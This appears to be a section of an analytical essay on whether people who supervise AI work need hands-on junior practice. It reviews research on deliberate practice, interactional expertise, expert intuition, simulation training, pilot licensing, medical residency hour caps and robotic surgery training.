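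Researchers dispute how much of the variation in performance deliberate practice explains. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies with about 11,000 participants. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected results. Deliberate practice accounted for 14% of the variation in performance overall, with 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. The figure for professions, which is the most relevant to training lawyers or doctors, is uncertain because it comes from only seven results covering 321 people.

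Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reply that the analysis counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. Using only the studies that met their stricter criteria, they estimate that deliberate practice explains 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson's definition kept changing. They point out that in an earlier reply he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own.

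This dispute matters less for junior work than it may seem. The percentages measure how much of the difference in people's performance is explained by practice, not whether anyone could become skilled without it. If every associate at a firm had drafted contracts for exactly 2,000 hours, those hours would explain none of the differences between them, even if none of them could have learned without drafting. Neither side claims that hours on the job are what counts. Ericsson and Harwell call simply doing one's job "naïve practice" and distinguish it from practice aimed at improvement. So research on deliberate practice supports doing the task repeatedly and with correction, but gives little support to the idea that the task has to be part of a job.

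### Learning a specialty by talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans go further, arguing that some people can learn to judge a specialty without practicing it. People with this "interactional expertise" can discuss and judge the work competently but could not do it themselves. In Collins and Evans's view, they acquire it by spending years in conversation with practitioners.

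Collins is the best-known example. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he attended nearly every conference held by the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space and time), and he talked physics with them over meals. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of what he had learned.

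In the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a second physicist from the field and Collins each answered them. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two mistook Collins for the physicist.

By the second test, about a decade later, Collins had much less contact with the field. He and three gravitational-wave physicists answered eight new questions, such as which kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew Collins's work also answered them. Several groups then marked the anonymized answers out of a total of 32 points.

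| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins's answers almost as highly as their colleagues' and well above the astronomers'. Collins, a sociologist, had learned more about the field from years of conversation than the astronomers had from their physics degrees and from working close to the specialists.

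A supervisor has to catch errors, which is a different skill from answering questions well. Marking answers is closer to that skill, and the marks Collins gave are encouraging at first sight. He separated the specialists from the astronomers by 10 points, slightly more than the specialists did. The two social scientists with no background in the subject saw hardly any difference between anyone, so they would have been little use as supervisors.

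But Collins also marked down several of the physicists' correct answers. On the question about underground detectors, he thought all the physicists were wrong. He remembered that wind disturbs a detector by changing the density of the air above it, which shifts the pull of gravity on its mirrors. Physicists had thought this effect was important around 2000, but they had since concluded that the main problem was small ripples in the ground. Collins had missed the change. A supervisor who made this mistake would have rejected good work, as the inexperienced radiologists did with correct AI suggestions.

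Collins attributes this mistake to fading contact with the field and says a short conversation would have corrected it. A physicist who had stopped following the field might have made the same mistake. The result is therefore more a reason for supervisors to keep up with current work than a reason to doubt that someone can learn judgment through conversation.

A larger problem is that the test did not include expert answers with subtle errors added. The weak answers came from people who did not know the subject, and their ignorance probably showed. But an AI's wrong answer may use all the right vocabulary. Collins could not do the calculations, so he would have had to ask someone who could to check them for errors.

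Collins also describes a kind of judgment that may not carry over to AI. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that looked to outsiders like a major discovery. When Collins asked specialists about it, he found that none had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. Specialists save a lot of effort by knowing whose claims to take seriously, and Collins considers this the hardest part of his expertise to rebuild. This knowledge won't help much with a language model, which may write a good clause and a bad one in the same contract.

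Even if Collins could have supervised the physicists, he is only one person, and he helped design the test he took. Collins and his colleagues have run similar tests on other people, in which blind people pretend to be sighted and sighted people pretend to be blind. The blind people do much better, presumably because they have spent their lives listening to sighted people talk about what they see. Still, talking like a sighted person is a different skill from noticing a flaw in a picture.

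Interactional expertise also depends on other people doing the work. Collins writes that someone could learn what it is to play tennis by talking to tennis players, but only if there are tennis players to talk to. Similarly, a few supervisors could learn contract law by talking to practicing lawyers, but if nobody drafted contracts any more, the next generation would have no one to learn from. The tests are therefore evidence against the strong claim for an individual, but a whole profession could not train itself this way.

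### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while Klein studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were remarkably good. When they compared their findings, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them.

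A building on fire meets the first condition, because there are probably signs that it is about to collapse. The stock market does not, because any public sign that a share will rise has already affected its price. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and accountants, but poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, court judges and people who select job candidates. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at only some of their tasks. For example, auditors may judge unpaid invoices well but be much worse at spotting fraud.

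Much junior work fails the second condition. A partner may correct an associate's draft contract by the next day, but the corrections show only what the partner would have written. Only a dispute would show whether a clause protects the client, and that may come years later, when the associate may have left the firm. A junior engineer learns within minutes whether a script passes its tests, but may never hear that it damaged the real data. A doctor who misses a growth during a colonoscopy usually doesn't find out that day.

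Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true, and each case made him more confident. A law partner who has used a faulty clause for 20 years without a dispute may also feel sure of it, and will teach it to the associates. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't judge whether an intuition is sound by how confident they feel.

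Studies of practice support the same conclusion. Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 24% of the variation in performance at highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4% at unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

A training course can sometimes give better feedback than the job does, because it can use old cases whose outcomes are known. Trainees could review contracts that ended up in court, or scans that were later checked by biopsy. But a course can easily fail the first condition by leaving out the messy details of real work. An engineer who practiced only on tidy databases would not learn to expect notes in a phone number field.

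### Worked examples, image sets and simulators

For complete beginners, doing a task may be an inefficient way to learn it. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985), some students solved equations while others studied some of the same equations with every step of the solution written out. The students who studied the worked examples needed less time, and afterward they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they were no better at other kinds of problems. The usual explanation is that novices who are busy looking for an answer have little attention left to notice how the solution works.

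In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught industrial trainees to write simple programs for electrical circuits. The trainees learned more from worked examples at first, but once they had some experience, they learned more by solving problems themselves. Reading good contracts might therefore replace a law associate's first weeks of drafting, but probably not the months after that.

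An AI's draft is also a poor worked example. A textbook example is correct and shows each step, whereas the draft may be wrong and shows only the result. (A later section covers whether novices learn anything lasting from working with AI.)

Sorting images is easier to teach away from the job, because a teacher can collect hundreds of cases and attach the right answer to each. In *How Much Practice Is Enough?*, Pusic, Pecaric and Boutis (2011) gave trainee doctors 234 X-rays of children's ankles to classify and told them after each one whether they were right. The trainees' accuracy rose as they worked through the set. A trainee on an ordinary hospital rotation could take a very long time to see that many cases, and might not learn every final diagnosis.

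This kind of learning takes little understanding. *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) reports that pigeons rewarded with food for correct answers learned to tell cancerous from benign breast tissue in about two weeks. They were right roughly 85% of the time, including on slides they had never seen. With suspicious masses on mammograms, they memorized the training images but could not classify new ones. An image set can therefore teach detection, but learners need to be tested on new images. Detection is also only part of supervision, which includes explaining what is wrong and what to do about it.

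Simulators let trainees practice the rest of the task too. The best test of whether they can replace real work comes from nursing. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned students at ten American nursing schools to spend up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their clinical hours treating mannequins or actors in simulations, and the rest with real patients. The three groups did about equally well on tests of knowledge and on the licensing exam. Managers also rated the groups about equally during their first six months as nurses.

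This study is strong evidence that simulation can replace a good deal of hands-on training, because the researchers assigned students to it at random and followed them into their jobs. But every group spent at least half its clinical hours with real patients, so the study can't show that those hours were unnecessary. The schools also had trained staff to run the simulations and discuss them afterward, and a hospital or law firm would have to pay for such staff.

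### Judges who can't do the vault

Some qualified gymnastics judges have never been able to perform the moves they score, so gymnastics allows a direct comparison between people who learned by watching and people who learned by doing. In *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas recruited 23 such judges and 23 sports students. The judges had about eight years' judging experience but had never managed a handspring on the vault. The students could do the handspring but had never judged and did not know the scoring rules. Both groups scored videos of 20 handsprings from zero to eight.

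The students gave scores about a point lower on average, but the two groups ranked the gymnasts in nearly the same order (correlation 0.87). So people who had only watched and people who had only performed largely agreed on who was better. Heinen and colleagues conclude that either kind of experience can help. But the study did not measure how accurate either group was, and ranking whole performances is easier than finding the one fault in a performance that looks good.

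Other studies disagree on whether being able to perform a skill helps people judge it. In a test of 58 gymnastics judges, those who could perform a particular balance beam skill judged it better than those who could not. In another test, 35 judges scored a vault. Judges with a higher license did better, but being able to perform the vault made no difference to how well they judged. This ability did affect where they looked. Those who could perform the vault had gaze patterns much like those of the highly licensed judges, but looked more at the gymnasts' feet.

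Perhaps the answer depends on the task. Pizzera and Raab studied 370 officials from soccer, handball, ice hockey and trampoline. They found that experience of playing, watching and officiating mattered to different degrees in each sport. They suggest that people should specialize in officiating early in some sports but first spend time as athletes or spectators in others.

These results are evidence against the strong claim, since some people judge well without having done the thing they judge. They are weaker evidence against the idea that judges need practice at judging. A gymnastics judge spends years scoring real competitions, and beginners presumably learn much of what they know from more experienced judges. The equivalent for AI supervision would be to train associates as reviewers from the start, giving them plenty of contracts to review and telling them what they missed.

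### Flight hours or simulator hours?

Regulators have reached very different answers about how much real work a beginner needs before becoming an airline pilot. In the United States, a first officer once needed only a commercial pilot's license, which takes about 250 flight hours. After a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, Congress raised the requirement. Since 2013, first officers have generally needed 1,500 hours, with lower minimums for former military pilots (750) and graduates of approved aviation degrees (1,000 for a bachelor's degree).

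The Colgan crash was an odd reason for the 1,500-hour rule, because both pilots already had well over 1,500 hours. Many American pilots now build their hours by teaching beginners in small planes. This is a kind of hands-on junior work, but it gives them little practice flying a jet, working with a second pilot or following an airline's procedures.

Many countries offer the multi-crew pilot license, which the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced in 2006. It requires at least 240 hours of training, and students typically spend most of them in simulators, learning to work as part of an airline crew. Instructors check whether students can perform specific tasks instead of relying mainly on hours flown. Airlines in Europe and Asia have employed graduates as first officers for well over a decade.

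The *Pilot Source Study* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2010) examined the training records of 2,156 pilots hired by American regional airlines before the rule changed. Recruits hired with 500 to 1,000 flight hours did best in airline training, better than those with more. Graduates of accredited college flight programs and people with flight instructor certificates also did well. What recruits had practiced seems to have mattered more than how many hours they had flown.

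The study can't show that extra hours did any harm. Airlines probably hired pilots with few hours only if they looked promising, while some pilots with many hours may have struggled to find an airline job earlier. Finishing a training course without extra lessons is also a limited measure of a pilot's ability and might not predict who would diagnose a failed instrument. Comparisons between the two kinds of license are also hard to interpret, because airlines often select multi-crew students themselves and train them for their own planes.

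The multi-crew license is good evidence that a simulator can replace much of the flying that pilots would otherwise do before joining an airline. Simulator training does not replace junior work altogether, because graduates still fly real passengers as copilots beside a captain for years before they can take command. A law firm that followed this model would give its recruits a few months of intensive exercises, but it would still need to put them to work on real contracts afterward, with a partner checking them.

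## What happened when doctors' training hours were cut?

After medical school, American doctors spend several years as residents, treating hospital patients under the supervision of senior doctors who give them more responsibility as they improve. This is hands-on junior work in which a mistake can kill someone. In 2003 a new rule cut residents' hours across the country, which let researchers check whether doctors who had done less of this work were worse at their jobs afterward.

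The campaign for shorter hours grew out of one patient's death. As *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* recounts, Libby Zion died in a Manhattan hospital in 1984 under the care of tired residents, and New York State began restricting residents' hours in 1989. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees residency programs, set national limits in 2003. Lark, Airhart and colleagues (2025), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, a review that the council commissioned, describe how the rules changed:

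- **2003:** no more than 80 hours a week, and no more than 24 hours in an overnight shift, plus up to six hours to finish up.
- **2011:** no more than 16 hours in a shift for first-year residents, known as interns.
- **2017:** no separate 16-hour limit for interns. The 80-hour week stayed.

The next change looks small. ACGME's draft *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) would keep the 80-hour week and the 24-hour shift but reduce the minimum rest after a 24-hour shift from 14 hours to 12. The council published the draft for comment in September and proposes to apply it from July 2028.

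### How much practice did residents lose?

An example with invented numbers shows how a cap can reduce training. Suppose a surgical resident used to work 95 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for five years, or 22,800 hours in total. An 80-hour cap would reduce that to 19,200. The resident would lose 3,600 hours (16%), or about 38 weeks of work at the old pace. If operations fell in proportion, a resident who would have taken part in 1,000 would take part in about 840.

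The real loss was probably about this large. Kelz, Niknam and colleagues (2020), in *Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons*, estimated it at six months to a year of clinical training.

The reform is a useful natural experiment because residents did not choose which rules they trained under. Doctors who finished in 2002 trained without a cap on their hours, while those who started in 2003 trained under one, mostly because of when they were born. Both groups went on to do the same job. The main complication is that medicine kept improving, so patients of doctors trained after 2003 might have done better for reasons unrelated to training.

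### Patients treated by residents

Much of the research on duty hours is about whether patients are safer when the residents treating them work shorter shifts. Patient safety doesn't show whether those residents become good doctors. A hospital can protect patients from undertrained residents by having senior doctors do more of the work, but the residents may still leave with less skill.

The two largest randomized trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, tested shift lengths. They assigned 119 surgery programs and 63 internal medicine programs, respectively, to either the 2011 rules or a flexible schedule that allowed longer shifts and less time off between them. In iCOMPARE, 30-day patient mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programs and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the others. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the flexible schedule if they could rule out a change in mortality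 more than one percentage point worse than in the other programs. They narrowly did, with an upper limit of 0.93 points. FIRST also found that the flexible schedule was no worse for patients.

Neither trial tested the effect of less practice, because both groups in each trial kept the 80-hour week. The groups' schedules also differed less than the rules allowed. Lark and colleagues reported that surgical residents in the flexible programs used the extra freedom only once or twice a month.

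Still, the trials suggest that opinions about training can be unreliable. In iCOMPARE, interns on the flexible schedule were more often dissatisfied with the quality of their education. Program directors, by contrast, were less satisfied with educational opportunities under the stricter limits, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study Examines Impact of 2011 Resident Hour Limits on Medical Education*. Yet interns in both groups spent similar amounts of time on patient care and education, and PSNet's *Education Outcomes in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (2018) reports that their exam scores did not differ.

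Shorter shifts look better in studies without random assignment. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies and found that shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of death within 30 days. But many of these studies compared patients before and after a reform, so the apparent benefit could come from other improvements in medicine. When the reviewers excluded studies that covered more than five years, the association disappeared outside surgery. The randomized trials showed no benefit.

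Shorter shifts can do harm if the workload stays the same. In ROSTERS, a trial in children's intensive care units at six hospitals, residents whose shifts were limited to about 16 hours made serious errors more often than those who worked 24 hours or more. The hospitals where each resident had more work fared worse. Lark and colleagues suggest that residents had to do the same work in less time and hand over patients more often.

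### Internists who trained under the cap

The argument about AI supervisors depends more on what happened after residency. In *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs*, Jena, Farid and colleagues (2019) studied general internists, who treat adults with a wide range of illnesses. Their data covered 485,685 hospital admissions between 2000 and 2012 from a random sample of older Americans insured by the government's Medicare program.

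The researchers compared internists in their first year of independent practice before and after the reform had covered all of residency. By 2007, new internists had trained entirely under the 80-hour cap. To account for general improvements in hospital care, the researchers also tracked internists in their tenth year of practice, none of whom had trained under the cap. If the cap had made new doctors worse, their results should have declined relative to those of the tenth-year internists.

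| Outcome | New internists, 2000–06 | New internists, 2007–12 | Tenth-year internists, 2000–06 | Tenth-year internists, 2007–12 | Adjusted effect of the reform (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 10.6% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 10.6% | −0.1 points (−0.8 to 0.6) |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 20.4% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 20.5% | 0.1 points (−0.9 to 1.1) |
| Medicare Part B spending per admission | $1,161 | $1,267 | $1,331 | $1,599 | −$46 (−$94 to $2) |

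None of the differences was statistically significant. Harvard Medical School, where Jena works, reports that the researchers looked separately at the sickest patients, for whom a small mistake could be fatal, and again found no effect on deaths.

An earlier study by Jena's group, *Exposing physicians to reduced residency work hours did not adversely affect patient outcomes* (2014), reached the same conclusion from data on nearly all hospitalizations in Florida between 2000 and 2009. It accounted for how many years of residency each doctor had done under the cap, and found no adverse effect on mortality or length of stay.

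These results make a large decline in new internists' performance unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. The confidence interval in the 2019 study includes an increase of 0.6 percentage points, or six more deaths per 1,000 admissions. Some doctors in the earlier group finished training between 2003 and 2006, so they had trained partly under the cap, which would make any effect look smaller.

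Deaths may also be a poor measure of an internist's skill. In both periods, patients of brand-new internists died slightly less often than patients of internists with ten years' experience, though these rates are not adjusted for any differences between the two groups of patients. If ten years of experience doesn't visibly lower the death rate, losing some months of residency probably wouldn't visibly raise it. As a related reason for caution, Jena told the journalist Lisa Rapaport that specialists, nurses and others also look after hospital patients. Such a team can make up for a slight weakness in one doctor. It might also catch an error that the doctor should have caught, and catching errors is the skill a supervisor of AI needs.

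Readers of the journal raised further objections in online responses to *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs*. One said the analysis did not account for similarities among patients of the same doctor. If so, the true margin of error could be wider than reported. However, the researchers did account for similarities within each hospital, which should cover much of the problem. Another reader pointed out that internists are a poor guide to doctors who perform procedures, because those doctors must also learn manual skills.

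### Did surgeons get enough practice?

A loss of practice should be easiest to see in surgery, because residents keep count of their operations, but studies of those counts disagree. Daitch and colleagues combined six studies of general surgery residents and estimated that the average number of operations fell by 0.65 standard deviations when shifts became shorter. The confidence interval ran from a large fall (1.34) to practically no change (a rise of 0.04). Of about 20 studies in other surgical specialties, ten reported a decrease, eight no significant change and three an increase.

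A program could also report a steady average number of operations per resident while some of its graduates had done far fewer than others. Daitch and colleagues cite an earlier review in which junior residents got less surgical experience while senior residents took over some of the clinical work. Kelz and colleagues cite a study that found larger differences between residents in how much they operated.

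Exam results are similarly hard to interpret. Kelz and colleagues cite studies that found higher failure rates on the board examinations surgeons take to become certified in their specialty. Lark and colleagues reviewed four studies and found no significant differences in scores. But those studies include the trials in which both groups worked under the 80-hour cap, so the results don't rule out a decline that began in 2003.

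Kelz and colleagues' own data contain a sign of such a decline. The share of new general surgeons' patients whose surgeon was board-certified fell from 86.7% before the reform to 76.1% after it, while the share for experienced surgeons rose from 88.7% to 92.2%. More new surgeons may have been failing the certification exams, or they may have been taking them later, for example because more of them went on to further training after residency.

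The strongest complaints come from the directors of fellowships, the programs in which surgeons train in a narrower specialty after residency. Mattar, Alseidi and colleagues (2013), in *General surgery residency inadequately prepares trainees for fellowship*, surveyed them across North America. 2 Minute Medicine's *Study suggests general surgery residency graduates unprepared for fellowship* (2013) reports that 21% of directors considered new fellows unprepared for the operating room. It also reports that 30% thought new fellows could not remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery on their own, and that only about a third thought they could operate unsupervised for 30 minutes during a major procedure. (Kelz and colleagues interpret the last two figures as shares of the new surgeons, not of the directors.)

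These numbers are alarming for people who had just finished a five-year residency. But the survey collected opinions at a single point in time, so it can't show whether fellows were any better in 2002. Many of the directors presumably trained under the old system, and Jena says senior physicians in general are quick to find their successors less prepared. MDedge reported the survey under the heading "Training, not time, is the concern", which suggests another explanation. Residents can spend plenty of time in an operating room without being allowed to do much, and Kelz and colleagues cite separate research on residents' limited autonomy.

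### New surgeons' results

Kelz and colleagues then tested whether patient outcomes supported these worries. They compared general and orthopedic surgeons in their first three years of practice with experienced surgeons at the same hospitals in two periods: 1999–2003, before the reform could affect new surgeons, and 2009–2013. They randomly selected ten Medicare patients of each new surgeon and matched them with ten patients in similar health who had the same operations from an experienced colleague. This produced 2,578 pairs of surgeons for the earlier period and 1,820 for the later one.

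In the earlier period, 7.0% of the new surgeons' patients died within 30 days, compared with 6.3% of the experienced surgeons' patients. In the later period, the figures were 6.2% and 5.9%. The gap narrowed, though the change could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05).

Surgeons provide a better test than internists because their patients' death rate does seem to depend on the surgeon's experience. Before the reform, a new surgeon's patient had 13% higher odds of dying than a similar patient of an experienced colleague. If the cap had done serious damage, that gap should have grown, and the confidence interval excludes growth of more than about 5%.

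New surgeons did fall behind in other ways. Compared with experienced surgeons' patients, their patients spent nine more minutes under anesthesia than before the reform, had 8% higher odds of an unusually long hospital stay and cost $255 more. Kelz and colleagues suggest that surgeons trained in the later period may keep patients longer to avoid readmissions, and in general surgery their relative readmission rate did improve. That does not explain the extra time under anesthesia, which is the clearest sign of lost practice in any of these studies, since surgeons who had practiced less would be expected to operate more slowly.

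Kelz and colleagues deliberately left fellowships out of their analysis, which weakens the comparison as evidence about junior work. MDedge reports that about 80% of graduating general surgery residents sought fellowships, and Mattar believed many of them wanted to make up for gaps in their residency. If more of the later surgeons had done a fellowship, the extra year or two of training could partly explain why their patients fared no worse. In that case, the comparison would not show that surgeons can do without the practice they lost in residency.

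The researchers also found no suitable match for 14% of the new surgeons in the later period, compared with 6% in the earlier one, so the results may miss some surgeons with unusual practices. They looked only at inpatient operations that required an incision.

### Europe's 48-hour week

European residents work much shorter weeks. The Working Time Directive, a European Union law, limits the average week to 48 hours, and Daitch and colleagues date its enforcement in health care to 2009. The protocol for iCOMPARE, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education*, gives the normal working week in Denmark as 37 hours. European hospitals still turn residents into specialists, so training a specialist doesn't always require 80 hours a week.

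It is harder to say how much less practice European trainees get, because their programs can also run for more years. In an online response to Jena's study, a reader wrote that the directive had lengthened specialty training by at least one to three years, and that the previous limit in Britain's National Health Service was 56 hours a week. On those figures, five years at 56 hours a week would equal five years and ten months at 48, so an extra year would more than replace the lost hours. One reader's response is weak evidence about a whole continent, but the arithmetic shows why weekly hours have to be considered together with the length of the program.

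The research on Europe is also thinner. Only ten of the 108 studies Daitch and colleagues reviewed concern the directive, and they cover outcomes during residency, not how the doctors performed later. *Effects of the reduction of surgical residents' work hours*, a review of surgical training, left out ten European papers because the cuts they examined were not comparable with the American ones, which the ACGME applied uniformly and monitored.

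A study cited by Daitch and colleagues found that after the European directive took effect, fewer residents followed up on patients they had operated on. A resident who goes home before a patient develops a complication may never learn that something went wrong. Shorter hours could therefore reduce both practice and the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential.

### Fewer hours of the same work

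Residents worked fewer hours under the cap, but they still did the same types of task, including examining patients, proposing diagnoses and taking part in operations. When an AI drafts every contract, an associate may get no drafting practice. If people learn most from their first hundred contracts, cutting the number from 600 to 500 might hardly matter, but cutting it to zero would.

Hospitals could also choose what to cut. Kelz and colleagues describe a restructured residency with less wasted time and more support staff. ACGME's 2026 draft says programs should not routinely rely on residents to draw blood for routine tests, move patients around the hospital or handle scheduling. Giving these chores to someone else saves residents hours without losing much learning. An employer that adopts AI has a different aim and hands over whatever the AI does cheaply and well, which could be the work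 that taught beginners the most.

Less tired residents may also have learned more per hour, but the evidence that the limits left them better rested is mixed. In one study in Daitch and colleagues' review, interns had 18% fewer lapses of attention and 24% fewer car crashes after the 2011 rules, but iCOMPARE found no difference in chronic sleep loss between its two groups. If rest did help, the studies of independent doctors measured the harm of less practice minus the benefit of more sleep. An associate whose drafting goes to an AI also gets less practice, but may not get more sleep to offset it.

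Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Education Council Limits First-Year Resident Shifts to 16 Hours* reports that the 2011 rules, besides limiting hours, set out in more detail how closely seniors had to supervise interns. Closer supervision could have made each hour more useful, or it could have left residents with fewer decisions of their own. Either way, the later surgeons in Kelz and colleagues' study had less training and a different kind of training.

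Training hours may have fallen by less than the rules required. The Hospitalist notes that it was unclear how well programs complied in the first year, and in FIRST some residents, mainly interns, reported frequently working more than 80 hours. Jena and colleagues grouped doctors by when they finished residency, not by the hours they worked, so their study can't show how much practice each doctor lost.

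If Kelz and colleagues' estimate is right, the surgical results cover a cut of roughly 10 to 20% in a five-year residency. Within that range, they are good evidence against the idea that beginners need every hour of junior work their seniors did. They could somewhat reassure a law firm whose associates still draft five out of six contracts by hand, especially if the contracts they gave up were the most repetitive.

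These studies don't show what would happen if a firm's associates did no drafting, because all the surgeons in them had spent years operating on real patients before practicing alone. Surgical robots are a closer parallel, because they can take the instruments out of a resident's hands without shortening the residency.

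## What happened when robots let surgeons work without trainees?

In an open operation, the surgeon cuts the patient open and works by hand, usually with a resident who helps cut and stitch and holds tissue out of the way. In a robotic operation, the surgeon sits at a console across the room and steers robotic arms that reach into the patient through small incisions. The surgeon controls all the arms, including the one that holds tissue aside, and can do nearly everything without a resident's help. Someone still has to stand beside the patient to change instruments.

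In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Matthew Beane (2020) of UC Santa Barbara describes two prostate operations involving a resident, Kristen. In the open operation, Kristen leads while the senior surgeon's hands work beside hers, and she lets a more junior resident sew the last stitches. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic operation, she mostly watches and is unlikely to control the robot for more than 15 minutes. The senior surgeon knows that she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes.

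A law partner who gets first drafts from an AI is in a similar position. Once the partner no longer needs the associate to write drafts, letting the associate write one is a favor that takes extra time.

The comparison with AI is limited because the robot makes no decisions and the senior surgeon still performs every movement. The senior stays in practice while the resident falls behind, so robotic surgery is evidence about never-skilling but not deskilling. The evidence also concerns learning to do an operation, which is only part of learning to supervise a machine that does one.

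### What Beane saw

For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Beane spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five American hospitals. The fieldwork covered 94 operations over 478 hours, according to Beane's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Beane then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more top teaching hospitals, along with residents whom those surgeons considered either excellent or average, to find out what the excellent residents had done differently.

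In open surgery, residents learned well by watching, then doing the easy parts, then the harder ones. In robotic surgery, only a minority became competent by this or any other method. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports Beane's estimate that at most one in five residents at top institutions were succeeding. Beane also told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice". Both figures are one observer's estimates, and the research relied on observation and interviews, not tests of skill.

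Watching a robotic operation also teaches less than watching an open one. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* explains that a resident can see the instruments move on a screen but not the hand and foot movements that control them. *Intraoperative Teaching in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Kieslich, Jardine and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 publications, adds that beginners may see that tissue is taut without noticing how the surgeon keeps it that way. An associate who reads an AI's finished clause has a similar problem, because the clause doesn't show which alternatives would have been worse.

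When residents get the controls, they may not keep them for long. The senior surgeon can take over by tapping a touch screen, and everyone in the room can see a mistake on the monitors. Kieslich and colleagues describe "helicopter teaching", in which seniors manage every small action, leaving residents little chance to make a mistake and recover from it.

### How some residents learned anyway

Beane calls the successful residents' methods "shadow learning", because they bent or broke the norms of surgical training, mostly out of sight.

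These residents specialized early. Some began in medical school, seeking mentors or research projects that would get them near a robot, and neglected other parts of their training. Beane argues that this leaves them poorly prepared for an emergency. If a surgeon accidentally cuts a vein, the team may have to remove the robot quickly so that the surgeon can open the patient and repair the damage by hand. The early specialists have had the least practice at this. Beane bases his argument on how they trained rather than on how they performed in such emergencies.

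These residents also spent their spare time on simulators and videos. One resident watched an hour-long video of a procedure about 200 times. But surgeons often publish videos of their best operations, in which nothing goes wrong. The simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening to use it. Practice helped partly because it made residents look competent in the first few minutes of a real operation, and the senior surgeon was then more willing to let them continue.

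Finally, these residents found ways to operate with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some worked for star surgeons who ran several operations at once and appeared only for the hardest part of each. Others went to departments where the senior surgeons knew less about robots. According to Beane, those seniors were less able to spot flaws in the residents' robotic work and sometimes asked them for advice. The seniors were experienced surgeons, but not in this kind of surgery, which supports the second premise, that catching errors takes judgment about the work itself. The residents therefore got their practice partly by avoiding people who could have protected the patient.

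Console time is scarce, so giving more of it to residents who already looked good left less for the others. The successful residents also learned largely alone, which kept their methods from spreading. Beane concludes that the profession ended up with overly specialized surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

Beane's results do not show whether operating on real patients is the only way to learn. The successful residents combined simulators, videos and real patients, and nobody compared them with residents who used only simulators.

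### Second consoles

One remedy is a dual console, which gives the teacher and the trainee their own sets of controls and lets them pass the robot back and forth. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found 12 studies of dual consoles. In the only randomized study, 40 medical students tied knots on a simulator, and the second console made no significant difference to their speed.

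The studies of real operations are more encouraging but less rigorous. Leon and colleagues examined 126 hysterectomies and found that surgeons in advanced training controlled the robot for a median of 54 minutes with a dual console, compared with 39 minutes with a single console. They also performed more steps, with no significant difference in complications. But the teacher and trainee swapped control more often, and Kieslich and colleagues warn that teachers may step in too soon because taking over is easy. Many hospitals also lack dual consoles. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of 735 trainees and young surgeons, 46% had one at their center.

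Dual consoles also record who is controlling the robot, so researchers no longer have to rely on people's impressions. Wang, Woelfel and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the pattern*, used these records to study common operations at Ohio State University. Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, did the same for lung surgery there. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, collected reports from a community training program in Cincinnati.

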